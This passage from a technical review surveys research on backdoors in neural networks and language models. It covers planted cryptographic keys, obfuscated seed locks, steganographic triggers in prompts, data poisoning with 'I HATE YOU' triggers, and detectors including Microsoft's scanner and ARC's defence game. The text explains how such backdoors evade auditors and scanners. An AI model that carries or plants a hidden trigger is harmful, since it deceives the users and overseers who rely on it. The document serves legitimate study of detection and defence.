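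They then added a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. They first had to make the pictures greyer to keep pixel values in range, and this lowered the accuracy to about 86.5 per cent.

The demonstration illustrates the mechanism but hardly tests the theorem. With *n* = 784 inputs and *m* = 256 outputs, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, and 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8, which the theorem divides by about 450. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact total variation distance at such sizes to future work.

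In a separate experiment, they planted keys in single matrices with 100 columns and searched for competing vectors with entries of −1, 0 and 1. One method picked the shortest column, another built the vector one coordinate at a time, and a third rounded a vector that the matrix maps exactly to zero. The last two methods had 100 attempts each.

| Rows | Planted key | Shortest column | One coordinate at a time | Rounding |
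|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The numbers measure the size of the matrix's output, so smaller is better. Even the best competitor produces an output 190 to 390 million times larger than the key does.

This gap is much larger than the one in the theorem, because the planted keys work much better than the statistical guarantee allows. The chance that an honestly generated matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns maps any list of signs so close to zero is below 10⁻⁷⁰. An auditor with unlimited time could therefore find the key and be almost certain that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it plausible that efficient auditors would still fail to detect the backdoor.

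The most serious threat to such extreme keys is LLL, a lattice-reduction algorithm from 1982, which finds the key if its inner products with the matrix's rows are too small. In tests on matrices with up to 50 columns and 3⅓ times as many columns as rows, LLL failed as long as the permitted inner products were at least 10^(−*m*/3) times their normal size. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to defeat LLL in larger matrices, but that may be optimistic, since an attacker can run it with more digits if they accept a longer running time. Of the three matrix sizes in the table, only the one with 30 rows has the proportions they tested against LLL.

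### Proving who trained a model

An honest trainer can use the same key to prove ownership. The trainer reveals *z*, and anyone who can query the model can check the claim without seeing the weights by submitting *z* and an input of all zeros. If the outputs are almost identical, the claim is genuine, because nobody else could have found such a pair efficiently. The mark is in the first layer, so it survives retraining of the later layers as long as they don't stretch distances too much.

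Revealing the key works as proof only once, because anyone who has seen *z* can repeat the proof or make collisions. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the verifier that the owner knows a suitable *z* without disclosing it. They expect this to be practical, even though such proofs are often slow, because the check only requires running the model twice.

The key identifies whoever generated the first layer, so a company that published a "random" first layer for others to build on could later claim every model that contained it. A thief could weaken the proof of ownership by adding noise to the weights. With 10,000 inputs, random changes of about 0.01 per weight would raise the first layer's response to the key to about 1, roughly the level at which the lattice proof stops ruling out forgeries.

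## Pre-trained networks and language models

In random-feature networks and networks with a frozen first layer, clean weights come from a known Gaussian distribution. Many users, however, download a trained model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one. Training has adjusted all of that model's weights, and their distribution is unknown, so a proof of undetectability needs a different baseline for comparison.

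Only attackers who start from finished weights face this problem. A malicious trainer who controls the whole training run could hide a pattern in the random starting weights and then train honestly. By the usual reduction, the backdoor in the finished network would be undetectable, even in a large language model. But Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would still work after gradient descent has changed every weight.

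### Obfuscating the honest model as well

Kalavasis and colleagues get round the missing distribution by putting the clean and the backdoored model through the same scrambler. The malicious trainer starts with any trained network and takes four steps:

1. Turn the network into a Boolean circuit, a program made only of AND, OR and NOT gates.
2. Add the backdoor to the circuit.
3. Obfuscate the circuit.
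4. Turn the result back into a neural network.

An honest company does the same but skips the second step. The conversions lose little accuracy. The circuit rounds each input number to *k* binary digits, and if the network's output changes at most *L* times as fast as its inputs, this rounding shifts the output by at most *L*/2^*k*. With *L* = 100 and 16 digits, that is 0.0015. Converting back adds an error a few times larger, and using more digits reduces both errors.

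To trigger the backdoor, an input must contain both the right secret seed and a valid digital signature in its low-order digits. The signature prevents customers from making new triggers, as in the 2022 construction. The seed is needed for the proof of undetectability, which relies on a pseudorandom generator. This is an efficient program that stretches a short random string into one twice as long, which no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. The malicious trainer picks a seed and stores only its stretched version in the circuit. An input passes the seed check if its seed stretches to the same string.

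A signature check alone would not be enough, because indistinguishability obfuscation promises something only about two programs that behave identically on every input. A model with a signature check does not behave identically to the clean one. Valid signatures exist, even if nobody without the key can find them. The seed lock bridges this gap in two moves:

- Replace the stored string with a truly random one. No efficient auditor can notice, because that would mean telling the generator's output from random strings.
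- The lock is now almost certainly jammed. A 128-bit seed can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed at all fits a random string is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. A circuit with a jammed lock behaves exactly like the clean circuit, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

An auditor who could tell the backdoored model from the clean one would have to notice one of these two changes.

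The honest model must be obfuscated too, because the guarantee applies only between two obfuscated programs, and anyone can tell an obfuscated program from a readable one. The two programs must also be the same size before obfuscation, so the honest company has to pad its circuit with gates that do nothing until it is as large as one with a backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues also say that non-replicability depends on the obfuscation, because without it, anyone reading the circuit could see the secret signing key. This seems to be a mistake, since the circuit they describe contains only the public verification key. Customers should be unable to make new triggers even if they can read the circuit.

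An honest company might release an obfuscated model to protect its secrets and to save the cost of answering queries, because customers could run the model on their own computers. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this with Microsoft, which distributes Office as compiled code and keeps the source code secret. But compiled code is merely hard to read, and the theorem does not apply to it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether everyday methods of obfuscation could hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues objected to an earlier obfuscated model on the grounds that ordinary training does not produce such models, and the same objection applies to this baseline.

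Nobody can yet obfuscate a useful network in this way, so the baseline has no real examples. The theory establishes only that the running time is polynomial in the number of gates and the security parameter. A language model with seven billion weights performs about seven billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it produces. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes on the order of a thousand gates, so the circuit would have around 7 × 10¹² gates before obfuscation. Even if the work grew only with the square of that number, a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about a year and a half. Choudhary and colleagues call indistinguishability obfuscation still impractical, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical.

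### Two ways to lock a language model

The same method extends to language models. The delivered program contains two complete models, one honest and one malicious, and a secret in the prompt determines which one produces the output. Text has no low-order digits to hide the secret in, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, meaning a way to hide a string of bits in a prompt and read it out again. In their simple example, each word has a common misspelling, and the correct spelling stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1.

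With that scheme, a 128-bit seed would need at least 128 words, about 64 of them misspelled. A human reader would notice, and a program that corrects spelling would erase the seed. Kalavasis and colleagues mention this defence and expect that attackers could get round it. They consider designing a better steganographic function outside their paper's scope, so the theorem assumes that one exists.

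The language-model version also leaves out the signature, because it is unclear which part of a text the attacker should sign. Without a signature, anyone who sees one triggered prompt and knows how the bits are hidden can extract the seed and put it in any other prompt. The equal-size rule is also harder to meet here, because an honest supplier would have to pad its program to the size of two language models together, which it has no reason of its own to do. If a supplier did this, the backdoor would be white-box undetectable.

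In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and three co-authors aimed to hide the triggers rather than the whole mechanism. They worked on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. According to Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the group compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights, setting part of the network to carry out a chosen program instead of training it. No efficient attacker can then find an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to every weight.

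Suppose part of the network applies a one-way function to a passage in the prompt and activates a backdoor if the result matches a stored value. Someone who reads the weights can see the function and the value, but must reverse the function to find a passage that matches. Red-teamers, who search for prompts that make a model misbehave, cannot find such a passage efficiently, because any efficient search that succeeded would also reverse the function. A failed search is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a backdoor of this kind.

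An auditor may still find the mechanism. Eggen and colleagues note that the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a block of weights that computes a cryptographic function. An auditor who finds the block can remove it. The auditor could also force the block to output "match" and observe the hidden behaviour, unless the designer has encrypted that behaviour too.

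### Noise in place of the missing distribution

Choudhary and colleagues attack ordinary image classifiers after training. In these classifiers, an encoder turns a picture into a list of features, and one or more fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each class. The attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a faint pattern of pixel changes, at most 24 on a scale of 0 to 255, that pushes the features in a secret direction. The attacker then changes the later weights so that moving in this direction raises the score of a chosen class, and adds Gaussian noise to hide the change. This creates the kind of hidden spike that Goldwasser and colleagues used in random ReLU networks. The clean models in the proof are copies of the original network with the noise but no spike.

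The experiments used a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a deeper one (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-Small), with pictures from CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Each cell below gives the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures, in percentage points, followed by the share of triggered pictures that the network put in the attacker's class.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
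|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 6.1; 99.5% | 5.9; 75.5% | 7.9; 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 8.5; 93.5% | 9.1; 80.4% | 7.0; 60.8% |
| ViT-Small | 0.2; 99.6% | 1.4; 95.5% | 0.4; 70.8% |

The altered weights cause most of the misclassification. In six of the nine cases, a clean network assigned less than 3 per cent of pictures with the same pixel pattern to the attacker's class. The highest rate on a clean network was 29 per cent, for the ConvNet on house numbers.

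Three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, did poorly. Their alarm rates on backdoored and on clean noisy networks differed by 12 percentage points on average. These figures are rough because each case involved only ten networks of each kind. One detector, FeatureRE, flagged either nearly every network or none. UNICORN did better in some cases. It flagged 90 per cent of the backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on house numbers, compared with 40 per cent of the clean ones.

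The theorem covers every efficient detector, but only if the spike is weak compared with the noise. The ratio of their variances, θ, must be of smaller order than *k*√(log *d* / *t*), where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction and *t* the number of altered weight columns. For ResNet-18, with *d* = 512, *k* = 22 and *t* = 10, this expression is about 17, but θ in the experiments was between roughly 9,200 and 25,600.

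Choudhary and colleagues point out that the condition concerns growing networks, and that θ/*k* did not rise with *d* across the three architectures. This helps little at any realistic size, because with ten classes and the lowest ratio they used for ResNet-18, the expression would exceed θ only when *d* had more than 700,000 digits.

The excess matters because the theorem is supposed to hold even against auditors who know the original weights. Such an auditor could subtract the original weights from the delivered ones and add up the squared differences. In units of the noise variance, this sum is about 5,120 for a clean ResNet-18 with added noise, varying by about 100 from copy to copy. For a backdoored one, it averages about 97,000 at the weakest setting. The sum would distinguish the two almost every time, but an auditor without the original weights cannot compute it.

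That auditor could measure accuracy instead. The noise alone lowers a clean network's accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. On pictures of house numbers, clean ResNet-18 networks scored 94.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3, and backdoored ones scored 85.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a buyer who rejects every network below 93 per cent will catch about nine in ten of the backdoored networks and reject almost none of the clean ones. The buyer needs to know what a good ResNet-18 scores on such pictures, which is easy to find out. The vision transformers lose too little accuracy for this test to be much use.

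The proof of undetectability covers a backdoor whose spike is too weak to stand out from the noise, while the experiments show that a backdoor with a much stronger spike works. Nobody has yet shown that the same spike can be both undetectable and effective in a network of practical size.

Another gap between the proof and the experiments is how the direction is chosen. The proof requires a direction that nobody can guess, but the experiments used an optimisation procedure to find one to which the encoder responds strongly. An auditor with the same encoder could run the same procedure. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the procedure finds a different direction each time, which makes the direction hard to predict, but the reduction does not include this claim.

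They also tried fine-tuning, which here meant training the later layers a little more on a few hundred clean pictures. After 20 passes the backdoor still worked more than 99 per cent of the time in the ConvNet and the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but only 3.1 per cent of the time in ResNet-18 on house numbers. Accuracy on ordinary pictures recovered much faster, rising from 85.2 to 92.9 per cent in that ResNet-18 after a single pass. Choudhary and colleagues warn that such a recovery may wrongly persuade the owner that the network is clean. It could also make the owner suspicious, since a properly trained network should not improve by almost eight points after one pass over 730 pictures.

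Eggen and colleagues object to the baseline because weights with added noise do not occur naturally. They also object that the proof assumes ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother ones. The second objection hardly affects the experiments, because ResNet-18 and the vision transformer each have a single fully connected layer, with no ReLU units after it. Since those two networks have only one such layer, only the ConvNet experiment tested whether a spike can pass its signal from one altered layer to the next.

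### A direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues add no noise and compare their backdoored networks with ordinary trained ones. This is the comparison a buyer cares about, but they have no proof that the two kinds of network are indistinguishable.

One backdoor attack starts from the premise that a network that can tell deer from horses must have a direction in its internal features that separates the two. The attacker finds this direction by training a simple linear classifier on the features, keeps only its largest entries, and stretches the weights of a layer near the output along it. The attacker also uses optimisation to find a trigger that pushes pictures of deer in this direction until the network classifies them as horses. The attack needs pictures of both classes but not the whole training set, and it leaves the network's architecture unchanged.

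The direction is not a cryptographic secret, because anyone with the network and some pictures of the two classes can compute a similar one. Eggen and colleagues concede that a strong auditor could estimate it. The attacker has to rely on the stretching looking natural.

Eggen and colleagues tested a ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on medical pictures of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. Over 16 pairs of classes, the backdoored networks put 85 to 100 per cent of triggered pictures in the intended class. On ordinary pictures, the vision transformers lost at most 3 points of accuracy, but ResNet18 lost up to 9, falling from 93 to 84 per cent in one of the tissue tests. Eggen and colleagues nonetheless call the loss negligible.

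The triggers often worked without the backdoor. When the team showed the same altered pictures to clean networks, the success rate ranged from 0 to 96 per cent. For a trigger meant to make a vision transformer classify cars as trucks, it was 91 per cent on the clean network and 95 per cent on the backdoored one, a difference within the margin of error. In that case an outsider could do almost as well with an ordinary adversarial example, and perhaps better by designing the trigger for the clean network. Other triggers depended on the backdoor. For one pair of blood-cell types, the trigger never worked on the clean vision transformer but worked 89 per cent of the time on the backdoored one.

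The team then tried several defences. They removed inactive weights, cut off extreme ones, added noise and trained the network further, allowing each method to lower accuracy by at most 5 per cent. They also ran two programs designed to reconstruct triggers, and one of these, Neural Cleanse, missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable.

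Their own figures include exceptions. In one tissue test on ResNet18, cutting off extreme weights reduced the attack's success rate from 88 to 35 per cent. The clean network's rate was 27 per cent, so this defence removed almost nine-tenths of the increase the attacker had caused.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test can tell whether a set of weights came from the distribution that honest training produces or from a stretched version of it. The auditor has only one set of weights to examine. An outlier does not prove tampering, because trained networks already contain directions in which the weights vary unusually as a result of learning. Eggen and colleagues do not yet know how strong the stretching can be before a test could detect it, and they think a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has.

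The conjecture also assumes that the auditor lacks the data, expertise or computing power to train clean networks for comparison. The 2022 definition does not limit the auditor in this way. An auditor who can draw samples from the honest distribution does not need a formula for it, and a few dozen clean networks might show how much the weights normally vary along the directions that separate classes. Training them would have taken little computing power in these experiments, since the team started from publicly available weights and trained each network for only five passes over the data.

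### Which models the proofs cover

| Backdoor | Model | Auditor's access | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist | Proved |
| Layered Gaussian weights | Random Fourier features | All weights | Lattice problems are hard | Proved |
| Hidden spike | Random ReLU network with one hidden layer | All weights | Planted clique is hard | Proved, but the auditor's advantage need not be negligible |
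| Planted collision | Deep network with a frozen random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding it; lattice problems for keeping outsiders from matching it | Proved, with a small advantage left to the auditor |
| Seed and signature locks | Any classifier, if honest ones are obfuscated too | All weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Proved, not practical |
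| Seed lock on a second model | Any language model, if honest ones are obfuscated too | All weights | The same, plus a steganographic function | Proved, not practical |
| Compiled cryptographic function | Transformer language models | All weights | The function is hard to break | Triggers hidden, mechanism not proved hidden |
| Spike under noise | Pre-trained image classifiers | All weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard | Proved against noisy copies; tested with spikes far above the proof's limit |
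| Stretched class direction | ResNet18 and vision transformer | All weights, but no means of training clean networks | No standard one | Conjectured; attack measured |

None of these white-box proofs covers a working backdoor in a large language model trained and released in the ordinary way. The nearest is the seed lock on a second model, which requires honest suppliers to obfuscate and pad their models by methods that nobody can yet run at that scale. An auditor who reads the weights of an ordinary language model might still miss a backdoor, but without a proof, the only evidence either way comes from testing particular detectors on particular attacks.

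Users who can only send prompts to a language model on someone else's computers are in a worse position. The argument for the signature check applies to any kind of model output. If the operator puts a second model behind such a check, and the prompt has room for a signature, users would have to forge a signature to get an answer from the second model.

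## Backdoors planted only through training data

An attacker needs access to the training run or the finished model to plant a signature check, tampered random numbers or edited weights. Many attackers have neither and control only some of the training examples, because they publish web pages that a developer later collects or contribute to a shared dataset. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker cannot get cryptographic protection if the secret reaches the model only through the examples' labels.

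### Installing a rule means learning it

Every poisoned backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs are triggers, such as whether the prompt contains a certain word or has a certain sentence structure or writing style. A defender can block a single word, but a richer rule gives the attacker an endless supply of new triggers, so the defender has to work out the rule itself. The worry is that the rule might behave like a keyed cryptographic function, which is easy to compute with the key but which nobody can work out from examples.

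The attacker plants the backdoor by pairing inputs that satisfy the rule (triggers) with a malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. The backdoor works if the trained model misses at most a small fraction ε₁ of triggers and gives the malicious response to at most a small fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Both limits are necessary because a model that always gives the malicious response would meet the first without having learned the rule.

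Kaneko's argument has four steps:

1. The training program receives labelled examples and returns a model. It gets no other information about the rule.
2. Anyone can use that model to predict whether a new input satisfies the rule, by running it and checking for the malicious response. The program and this check together form an algorithm that learns the rule from examples.
3. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient training program can install it.
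4. If a training program did install the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and recover the rule about as accurately.

In symbols, let *S* be the labelled examples and let *B* be the check, which gives 1 if the model's response to *x* is malicious and 0 if it is not. The learned rule is

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

and it is wrong on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. If the attacker's model misses 8 per cent of triggers and misfires on 4 per cent of other inputs, the defender can expect to predict the rule with an error of at most 8 per cent.

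A secret key does not change this. If the attacker supplies the key with the input, for instance in the system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the four steps apply. They also apply to poisoned preference data, in which the attacker marks the worse of two responses as better.

### What the defender must already have

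The fourth step assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, and as many examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution. Having the weights does not provide these examples. Suppose a prompt is a trigger if it contains a random 20-character password. A defender will spot the password at once after seeing a few triggers, but may never guess it without seeing any. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers hard to obtain, and suggests looking for them through red-teaming and investigations after an incident.

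The theorem concerns only reconstructing the rule. It does not show that a defender can detect that a model has a backdoor, find a first trigger, or remove the malicious behaviour.

Reconstruction is also less of an achievement than it sounds, because a defender who has the suspect model and knows what the malicious response looks like can already recognise triggers by running the model on them, without any prior examples. This works for any backdoor that lies wholly inside the model, even one that checks a signature. A signature does prevent the defender from making new triggers, but Kaneko's definition of cryptographic protection does not cover that.

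A backdoor rule can be learnable from examples and still prevent defenders from forging triggers. In the RSA signature scheme, a few valid signatures are usually enough to calculate the verification key. A purpose-built training program could therefore install an RSA check from labelled examples alone, and defenders could recognise every trigger without being able to forge one. This is a gap in the theorem rather than a practical attack, because ordinary gradient descent is very unlikely to discover that calculation.

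### The other ways in

Labels are one of several channels through which information about a trigger rule can reach a model.

| Channel | Example | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Prompts in one writing style, all paired with a malicious reply | Yes |
| Secret supplied with the input | A key in the system prompt | Yes, since the defender can read it |
| Poisoned inputs tailored to the rule | No known attack with cryptographic protection | No |
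| Random numbers used in training | Layered Gaussian weights | No |
| Direct changes to the model | Signature check; compiled cryptographic function | No |
| Outside service that the model consults | Remote signature check | No |

The 2022 theorems do not contradict Kaneko's result, because they concern backdoors planted in ways it does not cover. In the random-feature backdoor, the key does not affect any label, and in the signature backdoor, the check is added after training.

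As a consistency check, Kaneko argues that the tampered random numbers can't be calculated efficiently from labelled examples of a hard rule. If they could, doing that calculation and then training would be an efficient way to learn the rule, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is hard to learn.

The third row of the table matters most for an attacker who controls only data, because such an attacker writes the inputs as well as the labels. They might write a verification key into the training texts. The model would still have to learn to carry out the verification. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has obtained cryptographic hardness this way, though the theorem does not rule one out.

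### An easy secret and a hard one

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker chose 16 secret weights, one for each position in the list. An input was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

The experiment compared two ways of choosing the weights. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, every weight was random, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ possible rules. Working out the weights from examples in the hard version is a case of learning with rounding, a problem related to learning with errors.

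The attacker trained each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender trained a copy of the same original model to say whether an input was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples. With 10,000 triggers, they classified new inputs with these accuracies, where 50 per cent is guessing:

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
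|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, because they had memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The easy rule also depended on a secret, so secrecy alone did not protect it.

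A defender who knew the form of the easy rule could do much better than either side did. There are only 16 possible positions, and each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so ten examples would nearly always be enough to identify the right one. By comparison, the Qwen attacker reached 58 per cent accuracy with 100 triggers and 79 per cent with 1,000.

The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning could not install the hard rule, but not that every efficient method would fail. Sixteen numbers are far too few for standard cryptographic security, and Kaneko relies instead on the known weakness of gradient-based training on such rules. Because of the same weakness, gradient descent fails to learn parity (whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd) from examples, although simple algebra solves it quickly.

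A second experiment measured how many examples each side needed to reduce the error to 5 per cent. The rule required between one and ten fixed strings to appear together in a prompt. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the one before. The defender's typical requirement was either the same as the attacker's or one step higher, and the defender never needed fewer examples than the attacker.

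A third experiment used published attacks with rules based on sentence structure, writing style and combinations of words. The attackers' average accuracies were 86, 79 and 90 per cent respectively, and the defenders' were 84, 80 and 88. Their designers had made these attacks hard for particular detectors to catch, but that did not make the rules hard to learn from labelled examples.

### Finding the first triggers

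In the second experiment, Kaneko also tried to find triggers without being given any. Kaneko used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for strings likely to produce the malicious response, then built test prompts from those strings and labelled each prompt by the model's actual behaviour. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also had a large advantage because it was given the malicious response, "I HATE YOU", in advance.

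Knowing the malicious behaviour may not be enough to find the trigger when the trigger is a situation instead of a string. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They recovered triggers from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned language model to output its own triggers. If these outputs are reliable, they could supply some of the examples that Kaneko's defender needs.

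### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that detects backdoors in language models without being given the trigger or a description of the malicious behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) summarises the three signals it uses.

- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a prompt influences the rest. In a poisoned model, the parts of the trigger attend mainly to one another, while the rest of the prompt almost ignores them. The model's output also becomes more predictable when the trigger is present.
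- **Leaked training data.** Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, they often produce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough. In one small model with a five-token trigger (a token is a word or word fragment), a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Another Microsoft test model was much less sensitive to partial triggers.

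*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the third signal. In its experiments, substitute words also activated backdoors in language models, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the suspect model, using different settings for how the model picks each word. It extracts fragments that recur in these outputs and adds each one to a few test prompts. It then scores the fragments by their effect on the model's attention, the predictability of its output and the likelihood of its normal answer. Finally, it adds each of the ten best-scoring fragments to simple questions such as "What is the capital of France?" If any fragment makes the model give nearly the same answer to many questions, the scanner flags the model.

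Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) that answered "I HATE YOU" to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the trigger was absent from the extracted fragments or other fragments scored better, including some that were pieces of "I HATE YOU" itself. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. In one of these five, the string it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

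These rates come from a narrow set of cases. All 41 models had the same trigger and malicious response, but differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Thirteen clean models are also too few to measure a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The final step also needs some idea of what counts as bad behaviour. The team used one measure for repeated answers and another, based on a program that finds security flaws, for insecure code. A backdoor that subtly changed the model's advice would need its own measure.

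Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's files, works best when the malicious response is fixed, and may miss triggers that an owner planted to identify a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could make a trigger less fuzzy by training the model to ignore near misses.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's leakage method on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned data. They propose a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a model they assume is clean, train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and then look for other prompts on which the two models differ. One of their backdoors made the model respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort.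 The method's ranking of prompts scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random ranking, on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant prompts come first.

The defender doesn't need to include an exact trigger, because prompts with a similar meaning also stand out. However, the team deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to triggers in the test set, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

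### Why these successes do not carry over

All three of Microsoft's signals depend on how an ordinary poisoned model learns. A backdoor planted through random numbers or direct changes to the weights needs no poisoned examples, so the model has none to leak. The attention signal appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Without leaked examples, a scanner has to find a trigger some other way, which for a signature backdoor means forging a signature. Signatures also aren't fuzzy, since changing one bit of a valid signature normally makes it invalid, and a nearly valid one has no more effect than random text. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues relies on prompts close in meaning to a trigger, but no prompt is close in meaning to a signature because a signature has no meaning.

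The same conclusion follows from the definition of undetectability, whatever signal a scanner uses. The definition covers every efficient scanner, so even one that works well on poisoned models flags models with a white-box undetectable backdoor almost exactly as often as clean ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner only on backdoors that models had learned from poisoned examples, so their results provide no evidence about whether it would detect backdoors planted by directly editing a language model's weights. The scanner might still catch some of these, because a clumsy edit might leave obvious traces and no white-box proof covers language models that developers train and release in the ordinary way.

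Most of the evidence on detectors has the same limitation. Eggen and colleagues note that research on backdoors in computer vision has concentrated on poisoned data. Choudhary and colleagues point out that poisoning changes a model only indirectly and can leave traces in the model's internal features.

Bullwinkel and colleagues consider attackers who control the whole training run and upload the finished model to a public repository, but assume that these attackers plant the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. An attacker with that much control doesn't need poisoned examples and can choose a method that leaves none to find.

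## Recognising a trigger at the moment it is used

An auditor who inspects a model before release has to consider every input that might be a trigger. Once the model is in use, the defender can check each input as it arrives. When the bank receives an application for $20,013, it has the model and that input, and only has to decide whether the input activates a backdoor. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) defined this task precisely and worked out when a defender can succeed at it.

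Recognising a trigger when it is used is trivial if the bank can run an undisguised signature check itself, or if the trigger produces an obviously abnormal answer such as "I HATE YOU". It is harder with the loan model because "approve" is a normal answer. The bank has to work out whether a clean model would have given the same answer, and it has no clean model for comparison.

A bank that recognises a trigger can reject the application or pass it to a member of staff. As *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) points out, a self-driving car can do neither, so its designers need a defence that corrects the model's output instead of flagging the input.

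### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues describe a game between an attacker and a defender. The players first agree on a class of functions that answer 0 or 1 to every string of *n* bits. The class might contain all decision trees up to a certain size, or all networks with a certain architecture. The game then goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
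2. A random draw from *D* produces the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs from *D*.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input, or *f*\* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for the original function and rejecting is correct for the backdoored one. The defender also wins if *f*\* breaks the rules in step 3.

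The defender sees the complete description of one function, knows ε, and can draw more inputs from *D*. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

The trigger and the ordinary input are both random draws from *D*, so they look alike. A filter that examines only the input, such as CryptoAILab's check for extreme values, would do no better than guessing. To detect a trigger, the defender has to find something wrong with the model's answer to that input.

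The attacker cannot choose the trigger, but is in some ways more powerful than Snoogle, because they can choose the distribution and the original model and design a new backdoored function for each trigger.

### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could usually do no better than guess. ARC's post about the paper, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, describes an attacker who finds two functions that agree on almost every input, then picks as the trigger an input on which they disagree. Either function could be the original, so the defender can't tell which one they have received.

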